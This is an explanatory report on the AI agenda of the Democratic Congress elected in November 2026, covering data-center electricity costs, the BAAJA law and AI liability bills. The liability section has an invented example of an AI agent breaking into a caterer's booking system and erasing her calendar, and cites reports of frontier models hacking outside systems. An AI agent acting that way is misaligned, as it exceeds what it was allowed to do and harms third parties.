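# The AI agenda of the incoming Democratic Congress after the November 2026 midterms

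## The November 2026 election and how Congress makes law

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both the US House of Representatives and the Senate. The new majorities take over on January 3, 2027, and will share power with President Donald Trump, a Republican whose term runs to January 2029. Democrats' plans for artificial intelligence range from addressing household electricity costs to banning superintelligent machines. Some of these plans are already fully written bills. Others are bills that a member of Congress or an aide has only said are coming, and much of what newspapers and law firms have published about the agenda is forecast. How far the plans get depends on how many seats each party has and on rules that let a minority of senators, or the president alone, stop most bills.

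### The result

Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats, Lee (2026) reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* on December 4, after the Associated Press called a recounted race in Minnesota. Republicans have 173, and two Louisiana seats go to runoffs. No party has won a House majority this large since 1990, when Democrats took 267 seats.

Democrats have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them, Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Angus King of Maine. Republicans have 44. The Democratic total reached 56 when the Associated Press called Alaska for Mary Peltola, according to Talking Points Memo's *Democrats Get to 56 in the Senate* (2026). Analyses from the first two weeks after the vote often give lower numbers because several races were still undecided.

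One of those early analyses, the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent election issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about job losses, utility bills that voters connect with data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January. WilmerHale advises companies that face congressional inquiries, so it has a commercial reason to stress the point, but investors seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly on fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly on doubts that the industry's huge spending will pay off, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

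The same report found that the outgoing Republican Congress mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass restrictions on it. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's cost to electricity consumers. One exception is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

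### Who will lead

House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for speaker on November 18. The speaker presides over the House and, with the other majority leaders, decides which bills reach a vote. Jeffries won the party's secret ballot 251 to 11 and needs 218 votes when the whole House chooses a speaker in January (Rosenberg 2026, *Jeffries Poised to Make History as Democrats Nominate Him for Speaker*). A group of newly elected progressives and democratic socialists announced that they had voted no. Even if all eleven opponents opposed him again in January, Jeffries would have about thirty votes to spare.

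Katherine Clark of Massachusetts will be majority leader, the second-ranking post, according to GBH's *Jeffries, Clark to make history as next House leaders* (2026). The new leadership team also includes Ted Lieu of California, according to Williams's *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027* (2026). Lieu is one of three members who lead the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, so at least one person on the leadership team specializes in AI.

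Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer of New York as majority leader on December 1 (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Two days after the midterms, Schumer had said that protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities for 2027. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who ran against him, wanted to change the filibuster, which means most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Stanton (2026), in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, interpreted the result as a choice for the more moderate candidate that will affect how the Senate works over the next two years. Schumer's leadership team includes Brian Schatz of Hawaii as whip, the member who rounds up votes, along with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Sanders. Sanders is the only member of the team who has publicly confirmed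 voting against Schumer.

Committee chairs, a level below, hold much of the practical power over a bill. No single committee handles all AI legislation. In the House, bills on electricity and on technology companies tend to go to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, which describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee. Authorizing committees write the laws behind federal programs and rules, while other committees set the budgets. In September 2026, for example, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee took up draft drinking water legislation that dealt in part with the demands data centers place on water systems. Frank Pallone of New Jersey has been the committee's senior Democrat, which normally puts a member first in line for the chair.

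The House Science Committee oversees the federal standards agency and, through it, the government's AI testing office in the Commerce Department. That office began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to WilmerHale; bills and articles from before the latest change call it CAISI. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, announced the day after the election that she would seek the chair (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). She told Reuters that Democrats would work on "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." The Judiciary Committee handles most questions of legal liability, and Jamie Raskin of Maryland is in line to chair it, according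 to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Robert Garcia of California should take over the Oversight Committee, which investigates far more than it legislates.

The Senate's nearest counterpart to Energy and Commerce is the Commerce Committee, whose senior Democrat has been Maria Cantwell of Washington. The senior Democrat on Senate Judiciary, Dick Durbin of Illinois, is retiring, so Democrats need to replace him there.

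No House committee chair is official before January. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) describes how the party settles most of these matters informally in the weeks after an election, then confirms them through leadership votes and a House rules package when the new Congress meets. Democrats may also set up select committees for particular causes. House committee seats are usually divided according to each party's share of the chamber, so Democrats, with about three-fifths of the House, can expect a large majority on each committee.

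### From bill to law

Any member can introduce a bill. It goes to one or more committees, where most bills fail. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing or schedule a "markup", the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill with a hundred sponsors can therefore fail because one chair never schedules it. Supporters can force a House vote by collecting 218 members' signatures on a petition, but that seldom succeeds.

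A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the full House. Recent House majorities have been narrow, and Michele Swers, a professor of American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that this let small groups within the ruling party "wield a lot of influence". With 260 seats, Democrats can lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republican support. That weakens the bargaining power of any one faction, whether it thinks an AI bill is too strict or too lenient.

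Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. A final vote there also takes a simple majority, but senators must first agree to end debate, and for most bills that takes 60 votes. Blocking a bill by refusing to end debate is called a filibuster. Even if all 56 members on the Democratic side vote together, they need four Republicans. The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule, not a constitutional requirement, so a majority could change it, as Democrats did in 2013 and Republicans did in 2017 for votes on presidential appointments. Schumer's victory over Van Hollen makes a change for ordinary bills less likely. A change would also gain Democrats little on contested AI bills while Trump is in office, because he could veto a bill that only Democrats support.

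The Senate can pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority, avoiding the filibuster, under a procedure called reconciliation. Senators can strike any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A tax on data centers might survive this rule, but a requirement that AI companies let outsiders test their models almost certainly would not.

Once both chambers pass the same text, it goes to the president. The president can sign it, let it become law unsigned after ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress is in session, or veto it and send it back to Congress. Congress can override a veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, which is why Reuters described the odds against any such legislation as steep.

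| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democratic seats in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | 260, with two races open |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 of 100 | 56 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260, with two races open |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 |

Members of Congress attach unrelated measures to bills that have to pass every year, chiefly those that fund the government and the one that sets defense policy. They do this because a president cannot veto only part of a bill. WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) listed both government funding and the defense bill among the work left for the weeks after the election, with funding due by December 11. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to attach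 AI regulation to must-pass bills.

A measure attached to a larger bill still has to pass both chambers, and the president may veto the whole bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, in part because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. It was the only override of his first term, and it required many Republican votes.

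### What happens to the bills of 2026

Each Congress lasts two years. The current one, the 119th, ends at noon on January 3, 2027, when the 120th begins. Any AI bill from 2025 or 2026 that has not become law by then expires, regardless of how many sponsors it had or what a committee did with it. To revive a bill, a member must reintroduce it, with or without changes. It then gets a new number and starts over in committee.

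For that reason, a 2026 bill is good evidence of what its sponsors wanted that year but weaker evidence of what Congress will vote on in 2027. Some sponsors will reintroduce their bills word for word. Others wrote theirs for a Republican Congress that was never going to pass them, and may now soften the text to win over Republican senators or toughen it because their own party controls the committees. Another member will have to reintroduce the bills of sponsors who have retired or lost their seats.

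### Terms that recur in the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest large models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A program that only reads X-rays is not a frontier model, however well it reads them. Because the frontier keeps moving, a law needs a measurable way to define it. California's 2025 frontier AI law covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each federal bill uses its own definition, so one bill may cover a model that another does not.

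Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. A system that outdid the best people at scientific research, programming, persuasion and business strategy would qualify. Chess programs have beaten every grandmaster for years, but they are not superintelligent because they do only one thing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 bill, defines the term more broadly and could cover systems that few people would call superintelligent.

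Politicians and reporters often use "pause" and "ban" interchangeably, though a member of Congress may well support one and oppose the other. A pause halts the development of more advanced AI until a stated condition is met. For example, a law might bar companies from training models more capable than today's until a regulator has issued safety rules. A ban has no end date, as in a law that forbids anyone to build or deploy superintelligence and has no provision for lifting the prohibition. People mostly use "moratorium" for construction, as when a county stops approving new data centers for a year.

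Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress set testing rules for frontier models and barred states from setting their own, California could no longer enforce its version. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a similar provision from its version.

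## Bills to keep data-center costs off household electricity bills

Congress has already acted on one part of the Democratic agenda. On December 3, 2026, a month before the new majorities take over, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Most of the act speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines and other projects, but it also makes large data centers pay more of the cost of supplying them. Democrats split over it, and some want to go further in 2027. The law addresses some of the ways a data center's costs reach other people's bills, but it leaves a large one that the new Congress could still address.

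Data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy has projected that they will use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028 (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The share is higher in some places because developers cluster where land and power are cheap and local tax breaks are generous, so a few regional grids take most of the new demand.

### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

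An electricity bill covers the cost of generating power, carrying it over long-distance transmission lines and delivering it through local wires. The generation cost includes a charge for capacity. In much of the country, utilities and other suppliers buy power from plant owners in a wholesale market run by an independent grid operator. The largest operator, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, plus Washington, DC. PJM holds separate auctions for capacity, in which plant owners commit to being available in a future year. Suppliers pay for those commitments roughly in proportion to what their customers use when demand peaks, and they recover the money through bills.

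In simplified form, the operator accepts offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough capacity for the forecast peak plus a safety margin. The last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region needs 100,000 megawatts and the auction clears at $100 per megawatt per day. New data centers then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, so the operator has to accept more expensive offers and the price rises to $150. The data centers pay $750,000 a day for their own capacity. The other customers need the same amount as before, but their cost rises from $10 million a day to $15 million.

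If a household's supplier must buy 3 kilowatts of capacity for it, including the safety margin, and passes on the full cost, an increase of $50 per megawatt-day, or 5 cents per kilowatt per day, adds $54.75 a year to the household's bills, or about $4.56 a month. Each extra dollar per megawatt-day costs this household about $1.10 a year. A household that runs little air conditioning on hot afternoons would pay less. One whose utility owns its plants, or has bought capacity under long contracts, might not notice the increase for years. Data centers are seldom the only reason a price changes, because old plants close and operators change their rules. Estimating the data centers' part therefore requires recalculating the auction without their demand.

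In this example, the data centers pay the full market price for everything they use, yet everyone else still pays 50% more. A law that only required data centers to cover their own costs would not have reduced that increase.

Grid upgrades raise bills in a different way. A utility can easily charge a data center for the wires that run to its site, but when a new customer forces it to strengthen lines and substations many miles away, deciding who should pay is harder because other customers use those too. Utilities commonly spread such costs over all customers according to their share of peak demand. If data centers make up a tenth of the peak and are the only reason for a $1 billion upgrade, the other customers pay $900 million of it.

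Households can also pay for demand that never arrives. A utility that builds a power plant normally recovers the cost, plus a profit, over several decades. If the expected data center shrinks or goes elsewhere, the remaining customers still have to pay for the plant. This is more likely when developers ask several utilities to power the same project, since each utility may plan for it. Utilities can protect other customers by requiring deposits, exit fees or long contracts with minimum payments.

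There is a reasonable argument that data centers lower bills, because much of what a utility spends is fixed and a large new customer helps pay for it. A utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year has an average fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centers buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and serving them adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If serving them adds $400 million, the average rises to about 11.7 cents. The break-even point is $200 million, where the new customers also add 10 cents in fixed costs per kilowatt-hour.

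The effect of data centers on electricity rates therefore depends largely on whether the grid has spare power plants and lines. Data centers that use idle equipment can lower the average rate, but later ones that need new equipment can raise it again. Evidence from years of spare capacity may not hold once that capacity is used up. Household rates can also rise while the average falls, because utilities charge homes and large businesses differently.

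Data centers may also raise household water bills. *Water & Data Centers* (2026), a policy paper that favors giving communities more control over projects, reports that municipal systems supply 97 percent of data centers' water. When those systems need expensive upgrades, residents rather than developers may pay for them. The paper puts data centers' direct water consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, with projections of 60 to 110 billion by 2030.

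### What Washington can reach

Since 1935, federal law has split electricity regulation between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent, oversees wholesale power sales and transmission between states. State commissions set the rates that homes and businesses pay, and states largely decide which plants to build. A data center that buys from a local utility is a retail customer, so states mostly regulate its bill, although some of the costs in it come from federally regulated markets and transmission lines.

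In June 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centers. The orders put operators on a "short leash" but did less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). In July, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reported that consumer advocates from five states objected that the order for PJM did not address who pays for shared grid upgrades.

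PJM then proposed to curtail power to very large customers that had no new generation to match their demand, which would have reduced pressure on capacity prices. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Congress could probably overcome the jurisdictional objection by changing the law.

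The administration had made its own request a few days earlier, in what *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called a rare filing at FERC. The Energy Department argued for continuously tracking whether large projects enter service or whether developers delay, shrink or cancel them. PJM could use that information to assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible. The proposal addresses the risk of building power plants for demand that never arrives, although the administration generally wants data centers built faster.

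### The bill Democrats blocked in September

Before BAAJA, the main electricity bill in Congress was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which News From The States called "relatively toothless". It would have required states to consider a framework under which data centers pay all their energy costs and the cost of grid upgrades, but states could have rejected it. Congress has used this approach since 1978, when it told state commissions to consider a list of rate-setting standards but let them decide whether to adopt them. The approach preserves states' authority over retail rates but does not guarantee households any protection.

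The House passed the bill 417 to 3. In September, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico blocked an attempt to pass it in the Senate, saying it did not go far enough, and offered an alternative (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). Republican leaders then scheduled a vote to advance it, for which they needed at least seven Democrats. The day before the vote, they had no firm Democratic support (Davidson, *Democrats gear up to tank data center legislation*, 2026). Peter Welch of Vermont, the only Democrat to have backed the bill, had changed his mind. Schumer called the bill "a fraud" and said Democrats wanted stronger bills by Heinrich and Chris Van Hollen. Democrats blocked the bill on September 30 (National Journal, *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, 2026).

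This was partly due to election timing. The bill's champion in the Senate was Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who faced a difficult race against Sherrod Brown and lost. Democrats said Republicans had brought the bill up to help him. But the objection to the text was fair, and moderate Democratic senators shared it. John Hickenlooper of Colorado told Davidson that he did not think the bill did anything, and Gary Peters of Michigan wished it "had some teeth". Both were open to a substantially changed version. The near-unanimous House vote suggests that many members of both parties wanted to be on record against higher electricity bills, but it is weak evidence of support for a mandate.

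### What the new law does

Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, negotiated BAAJA with the Republicans Mike Lee of Utah and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia. Each leads their party's members on a committee for energy or the environment. The nearly 500-page bill appealed to Republicans mainly because it offered faster permitting, with narrower environmental reviews and less room for lawsuits. Heinrich and Whitehouse got the section on data centers and provisions for more transmission lines, which wind and solar projects need.

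That section directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover both their electricity costs and the grid upgrades needed to serve them, according to Heinrich's office. Utilities must separately report how much electricity they sell to data centers. In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) explain the central mechanism, in which utilities charge data centers more for transmission service, which is under federal jurisdiction, and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay for transmission. The bill they studied also had a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of further protections that states could choose to adopt. BAAJA therefore imposes an obligation on transmission but, like the September bill, relies on states to act voluntarily on retail rates.

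Goggin and colleagues at the consultancy Grid Strategies estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion toward transmission costs over a decade, about $35 billion more than under earlier policy. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported their paper, and Heinrich's office uses the figure to promote the law. The extra $3.5 billion a year would equal about $27 for each of the roughly 130 million US households. Households would save less than that on transmission, because businesses also pay for the grid and would receive part of the benefit.

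The Rhodium Group, a research firm, produced a larger estimate by modeling the bill as its sponsors introduced it on September 30. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) projects that the law would lower household electricity bills in 2040 by $50 to $78 a year. Part of the savings would come from the ban on charging other customers for data centers' costs, and the rest from easier permitting, which would let cheaper power plants connect to the grid. Both papers predate the Senate's final vote, so they do not account for late changes to the text.

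Neither estimate means that bills will fall from today's level. The Rhodium figure compares two possible versions of 2040, and bills could rise in both. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy was more cautious about the years before 2040, in an analysis quoted at length in a hostile newsletter article, *This Is Chuck Schumer's Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data Center Bill* (Jones 2026). The Columbia analysts considered savings plausible but dependent on what companies build and who pays for it. State regulators can let utilities charge customers for a project's financing during construction, so households may start paying years before a new line lowers anyone's costs.

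The same analysis found a more serious gap. Data centers would pay the incremental cost of serving them, but the protections "would not reach higher wholesale capacity and energy prices", which the analysts called a principal way that data centers raise household bills in markets such as PJM's. In the invented auction above, a price increase of $50 per megawatt-day costs the example household $54.75 a year, about the low end of the saving that King and colleagues project for 2040. The permitting half of BAAJA may help indirectly, because new plants bring more offers into the auctions, but they take years to build.

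BAAJA's effects also depend on how FERC writes the rules. The commission has to turn Congress's instruction into charges that utilities can calculate, and the companies that pay those charges will have a strong incentive to contest the details. Heinrich is the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, which oversees FERC, so he is well placed to monitor how the commission carries out his provision.

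### Why Democrats split over it

The Senate passed BAAJA by 62 to 33 on November 19. Schumer was among the 15 Democrats in favor, while the Republicans Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota voted no. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176 (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). Forty-six House Democrats supported the bill against their leaders' wishes (Williams, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*, 2026). If those 46 had voted no, it would have failed by 222 to 203.

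Most of the Democratic opposition concerned the environment, and data-center charges were a lesser issue. MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) describes complaints about limits on court review and changes to the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. Jen Duggan of the Environmental Integrity Project predicted more gas plants for data centers and higher emissions. King and colleagues instead projected that US greenhouse gas emissions would be 5 to 148 million metric tons a year lower in 2040 because new transmission would bring more clean power onto the grid, with the size of the reduction depending heavily on what developers build. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada opposed the bill on the grounds that its changes to historic preservation law would undermine tribal sovereignty.

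Some critics objected to the data-center section itself. Allie Rosenbluth of the environmental group Oil Change International called the bill "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". The Columbia analysts thought its provisions could push some data centers to supply their own power off the grid. That would spare other customers some grid costs, but many of these data centers would probably burn gas.

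Trump had urged Congress to pass the bill, mainly as a victory for energy production. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) promotes it as a source of faster permits, lower costs and American jobs, and lists a Ratepayer Protection Pledge among the administration's key initiatives. Households have no legal claim if a company breaks a pledge, which is one reason Democrats keep asking for statutes. Still, Trump has now signed a law that imposes costs on the AI industry. Democrats got it by accepting a permitting overhaul that most of them voted against.

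### What Democrats have proposed for 2027

Schumer named data centers' energy costs as a priority for 2027 but did not commit to a particular bill. Two weeks later he voted for BAAJA, and he could now say that Congress has partly addressed that priority. House Democratic leaders opposed the law, so House and Senate Democrats begin 2027 without a shared view of what should come next.

Heinrich made a more specific commitment in August, when he released a data-center energy plan and promised to push it if Democrats won the Senate (Siegel, 2026, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). BAAJA may have incorporated some of that plan. A bill on capacity prices would be a natural next step, but it would have to do more than assign costs. It could require data centers to bring new power supplies, or to cut their use when the grid is short, much as PJM tried to do. Either requirement would be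 a heavy burden on companies that want to open data centers quickly and run them without interruption.

Other Democrats have written bills that cover more than electricity. Debbie Dingell of Michigan introduced the Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act at the start of December. *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026) describes the bill's federal permitting system, which would require developers to disclose their expected resource use and let nearby residents comment before a decision. To get a permit, a developer would need to cover the costs its project creates, including generation, transmission, local distribution and environmental damage, and reach agreements with local governments on roads and emergency services. The bill would also create an Office of Data Center Responsibility.

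Dingell's bill would extend federal power much further than BAAJA. Local governments usually decide where data centers can be built, and this bill would add a federal decision. Congress could attach conditions to the permit to influence costs that it does not regulate directly. Republicans who have just voted for faster permits are unlikely to welcome a new permit requirement, and some Democrats may also worry about the delay.

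Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on October 29. It would have the federal Energy Information Administration collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers. Operators would have to report who owns a site, how much power and water it uses, and which supply costs could end up on other customers' bills. According to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026), they would also have to reveal any nondisclosure agreements with public officials. Fines for missing or misleading reports could reach $1 million a day.

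Disclosure would help state regulators, who often set rates without knowing whether a developer has requested the same power elsewhere, and would give residents information before their council votes, but it would not lower anyone's bill. It is also one of the easier ideas for a Republican senator to support because it does not change the division between federal and state authority. Dingell and Vindman introduced their bills too late for a committee to do much, so both are best treated as drafts for the next Congress.

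Rep. Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to address data-center costs, water use and secrecy in one large bill, Broadband Breakfast reported on December 3. A combined bill could attract members who care about different issues, but it could also have to go through several committees and face opposition in each.

### A moratorium, or terms negotiated town by town

Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want a national moratorium on new data centers, which goes further than deciding who pays for their costs. Moderate Democrats tend to prefer community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises benefits such as road repairs, jobs or payments in return for a community's support. The party is divided along the same lines over whether to slow AI itself.

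A moratorium would stop new data centers from adding to peak demand, so it would relieve capacity prices in a way that cost-sharing rules cannot. It would also give up the benefit of new customers where a grid has room for them, and it would not reduce demand from data centers already running. A local agreement lets a project go ahead on terms that suit nearby residents, but a town can bargain only for itself, while a capacity auction spreads the cost over several states. Residents two hundred miles away may pay more for electricity without sharing in the benefits the town negotiated, such as a new fire engine.

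Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, the Democratic senators from Oregon, held up the final vote on BAAJA while they pushed for amendments, including one to ban data centers on public land. Such a ban would be narrower than a national halt and legally simpler, because Congress has clear authority over federal property. It would not affect most of the industry, because developers can build on private land.

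By early 2026, legislators had already introduced data-center moratorium bills in at least 11 states, and dozens of cities and counties had adopted moratoriums, according to *Water & Data Centers*. In the first three months of the year, local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed projects worth $41 billion. These were a small share of the nearly 3,000 data centers in development across the country, but developers would certainly notice the cancellations when choosing new sites.

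Voters added to the pressure in November by going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers across 10 states, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Gage also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

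These lopsided results come from places where a proposal had already made people angry, since a town that welcomes a data center has no reason to vote on one. Voters were also deciding about noise, water and land, not just electricity. Someone who rejects a nearby data center may be content for another county to have it, and may have no firm opinion about who should pay for transmission. The results are good evidence that local opposition wins when it gets a vote, but weaker evidence of support for a national moratorium. A moratorium would need 60 votes in the Senate, where BAAJA got only 62 even with the support of the president and most Republicans.

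## Bills on who pays when an AI system causes harm

Democrats also plan to change who pays when an AI system injures people or costs them money. Victims can already sue, mostly under state law that judges developed for careless people and faulty goods. Courts have barely begun to apply that law to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who owes damages when an agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be. Congress will have two main Democratic proposals to work from in 2027. The AI LEAD Act is a complete bill from 2025 whose chief sponsor is retiring. The CLAIM Act is a draft that Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has published but not yet introduced.

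### Suing over an AI agent today

Suppose an event-planning company uses an AI agent that runs on a large developer's frontier model. An employee asks it to book a particular caterer for a Saturday in June, but the caterer, who is self-employed, already has a wedding that day. The agent guesses the password to her booking system, cancels the wedding to free the date, and accidentally erases the rest of her calendar. She loses $80,000 of work. Nobody told the agent to break in, and she has never dealt with the company that made the agent.

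In this invented example, the caterer could try to sue the developer, the planning company or the employee. AI companies have disclosed several real cases in which their frontier models hacked outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

| Claim | Likely defendant | What the caterer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any of the three | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable loss |
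| Design defect | Developer | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous; in many states, that a safer, practical design existed |
| Failure to warn | Developer | The developer knew or should have known of the risk, and an adequate warning would have prevented the loss |
| Strict liability | Developer | A defective product caused the loss, however careful its maker was |

In a negligence case, the developer might argue that nobody could have predicted the break-in, but that argument gets weaker each time a company discloses a similar incident. The planning company may have been careless if it let the agent act without asking for approval, although a small business can reasonably expect a product to work as advertised. The employee is the hardest to blame because the request was ordinary. If a human assistant had broken in to get the booking, the caterer could probably have made the assistant's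 employer pay even if the employer had done nothing wrong. That rule is hard to apply to software, which is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a wrong.

Under strict liability, a defendant can have to pay for harm without proof that it was at fault. For a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, the injured person only has to show that the activity caused the harm. In product cases, the injured person must also prove a defect. Many courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether the maker should have chosen a safer one, which in practice is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

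Product claims also require that the software count as a product. An influential 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute defines products as tangible goods, and includes other things only if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, especially when customers reach it over the internet. The caterer faces another obstacle because she lost only money. Most states restrict negligence and product claims for financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and courts disagree about whether erased data counts as property.

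Hacking law is not much help either, because the main federal statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally responsible. His warning fits the caterer's case well, but it doesn't fit cases in which the victim can show that a person or company was careless.

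Websites have another defense, Section 230 of the Communications Act. Since 1996 it has barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post therefore generally has to sue whoever wrote it. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer has a weak claim to this protection, and the two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have said that it does not cover generative AI. Its coverage is less clear when a chatbot mostly repeats other people's web pages. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and treated them as the company's own expression, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The ruling does not bind American courts. Section 230 should matter little to the caterer, whose complaint is about what the agent did, not what it wrote.

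### Chatbots and children

The best-known lawsuits involve teenagers. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, which had ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge ruled that the app could be a product because Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. At that early stage, the judge also declined to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

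Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement avoided a trial, so the product ruling remains one judge's preliminary decision, which other courts can follow or reject.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. Families have continued to bring cases. In early November 2026 Claims Journal reported on a lawsuit alleging that a Google AI tool used in school caused a teenager's mental health crisis.

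These cases have an advantage over the caterer's because product law covers death and serious illness. But causation is harder to prove, since the developer can point to other troubles in a teenager's life, whereas computer logs might show how an agent entered a booking system.

Another bill, the GUARD Act, directly addresses children's use of chatbots. Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced it in October 2025, and its cosponsors include two Democrats, Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy of Connecticut. It would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Companies would have to verify users' ages and could face criminal penalties if their chatbots solicited sexual conversations with children or encouraged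 them to harm themselves, Mollenkamp reported. The AI LEAD Act would do more for families because it would let them sue, while criminal penalties do not by themselves compensate them.

### The AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin of Illinois introduced the AI LEAD Act with Hawley on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a right to sue developers in federal court and would classify AI as a product, settling a dispute over whether it is one. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, shows no later action.

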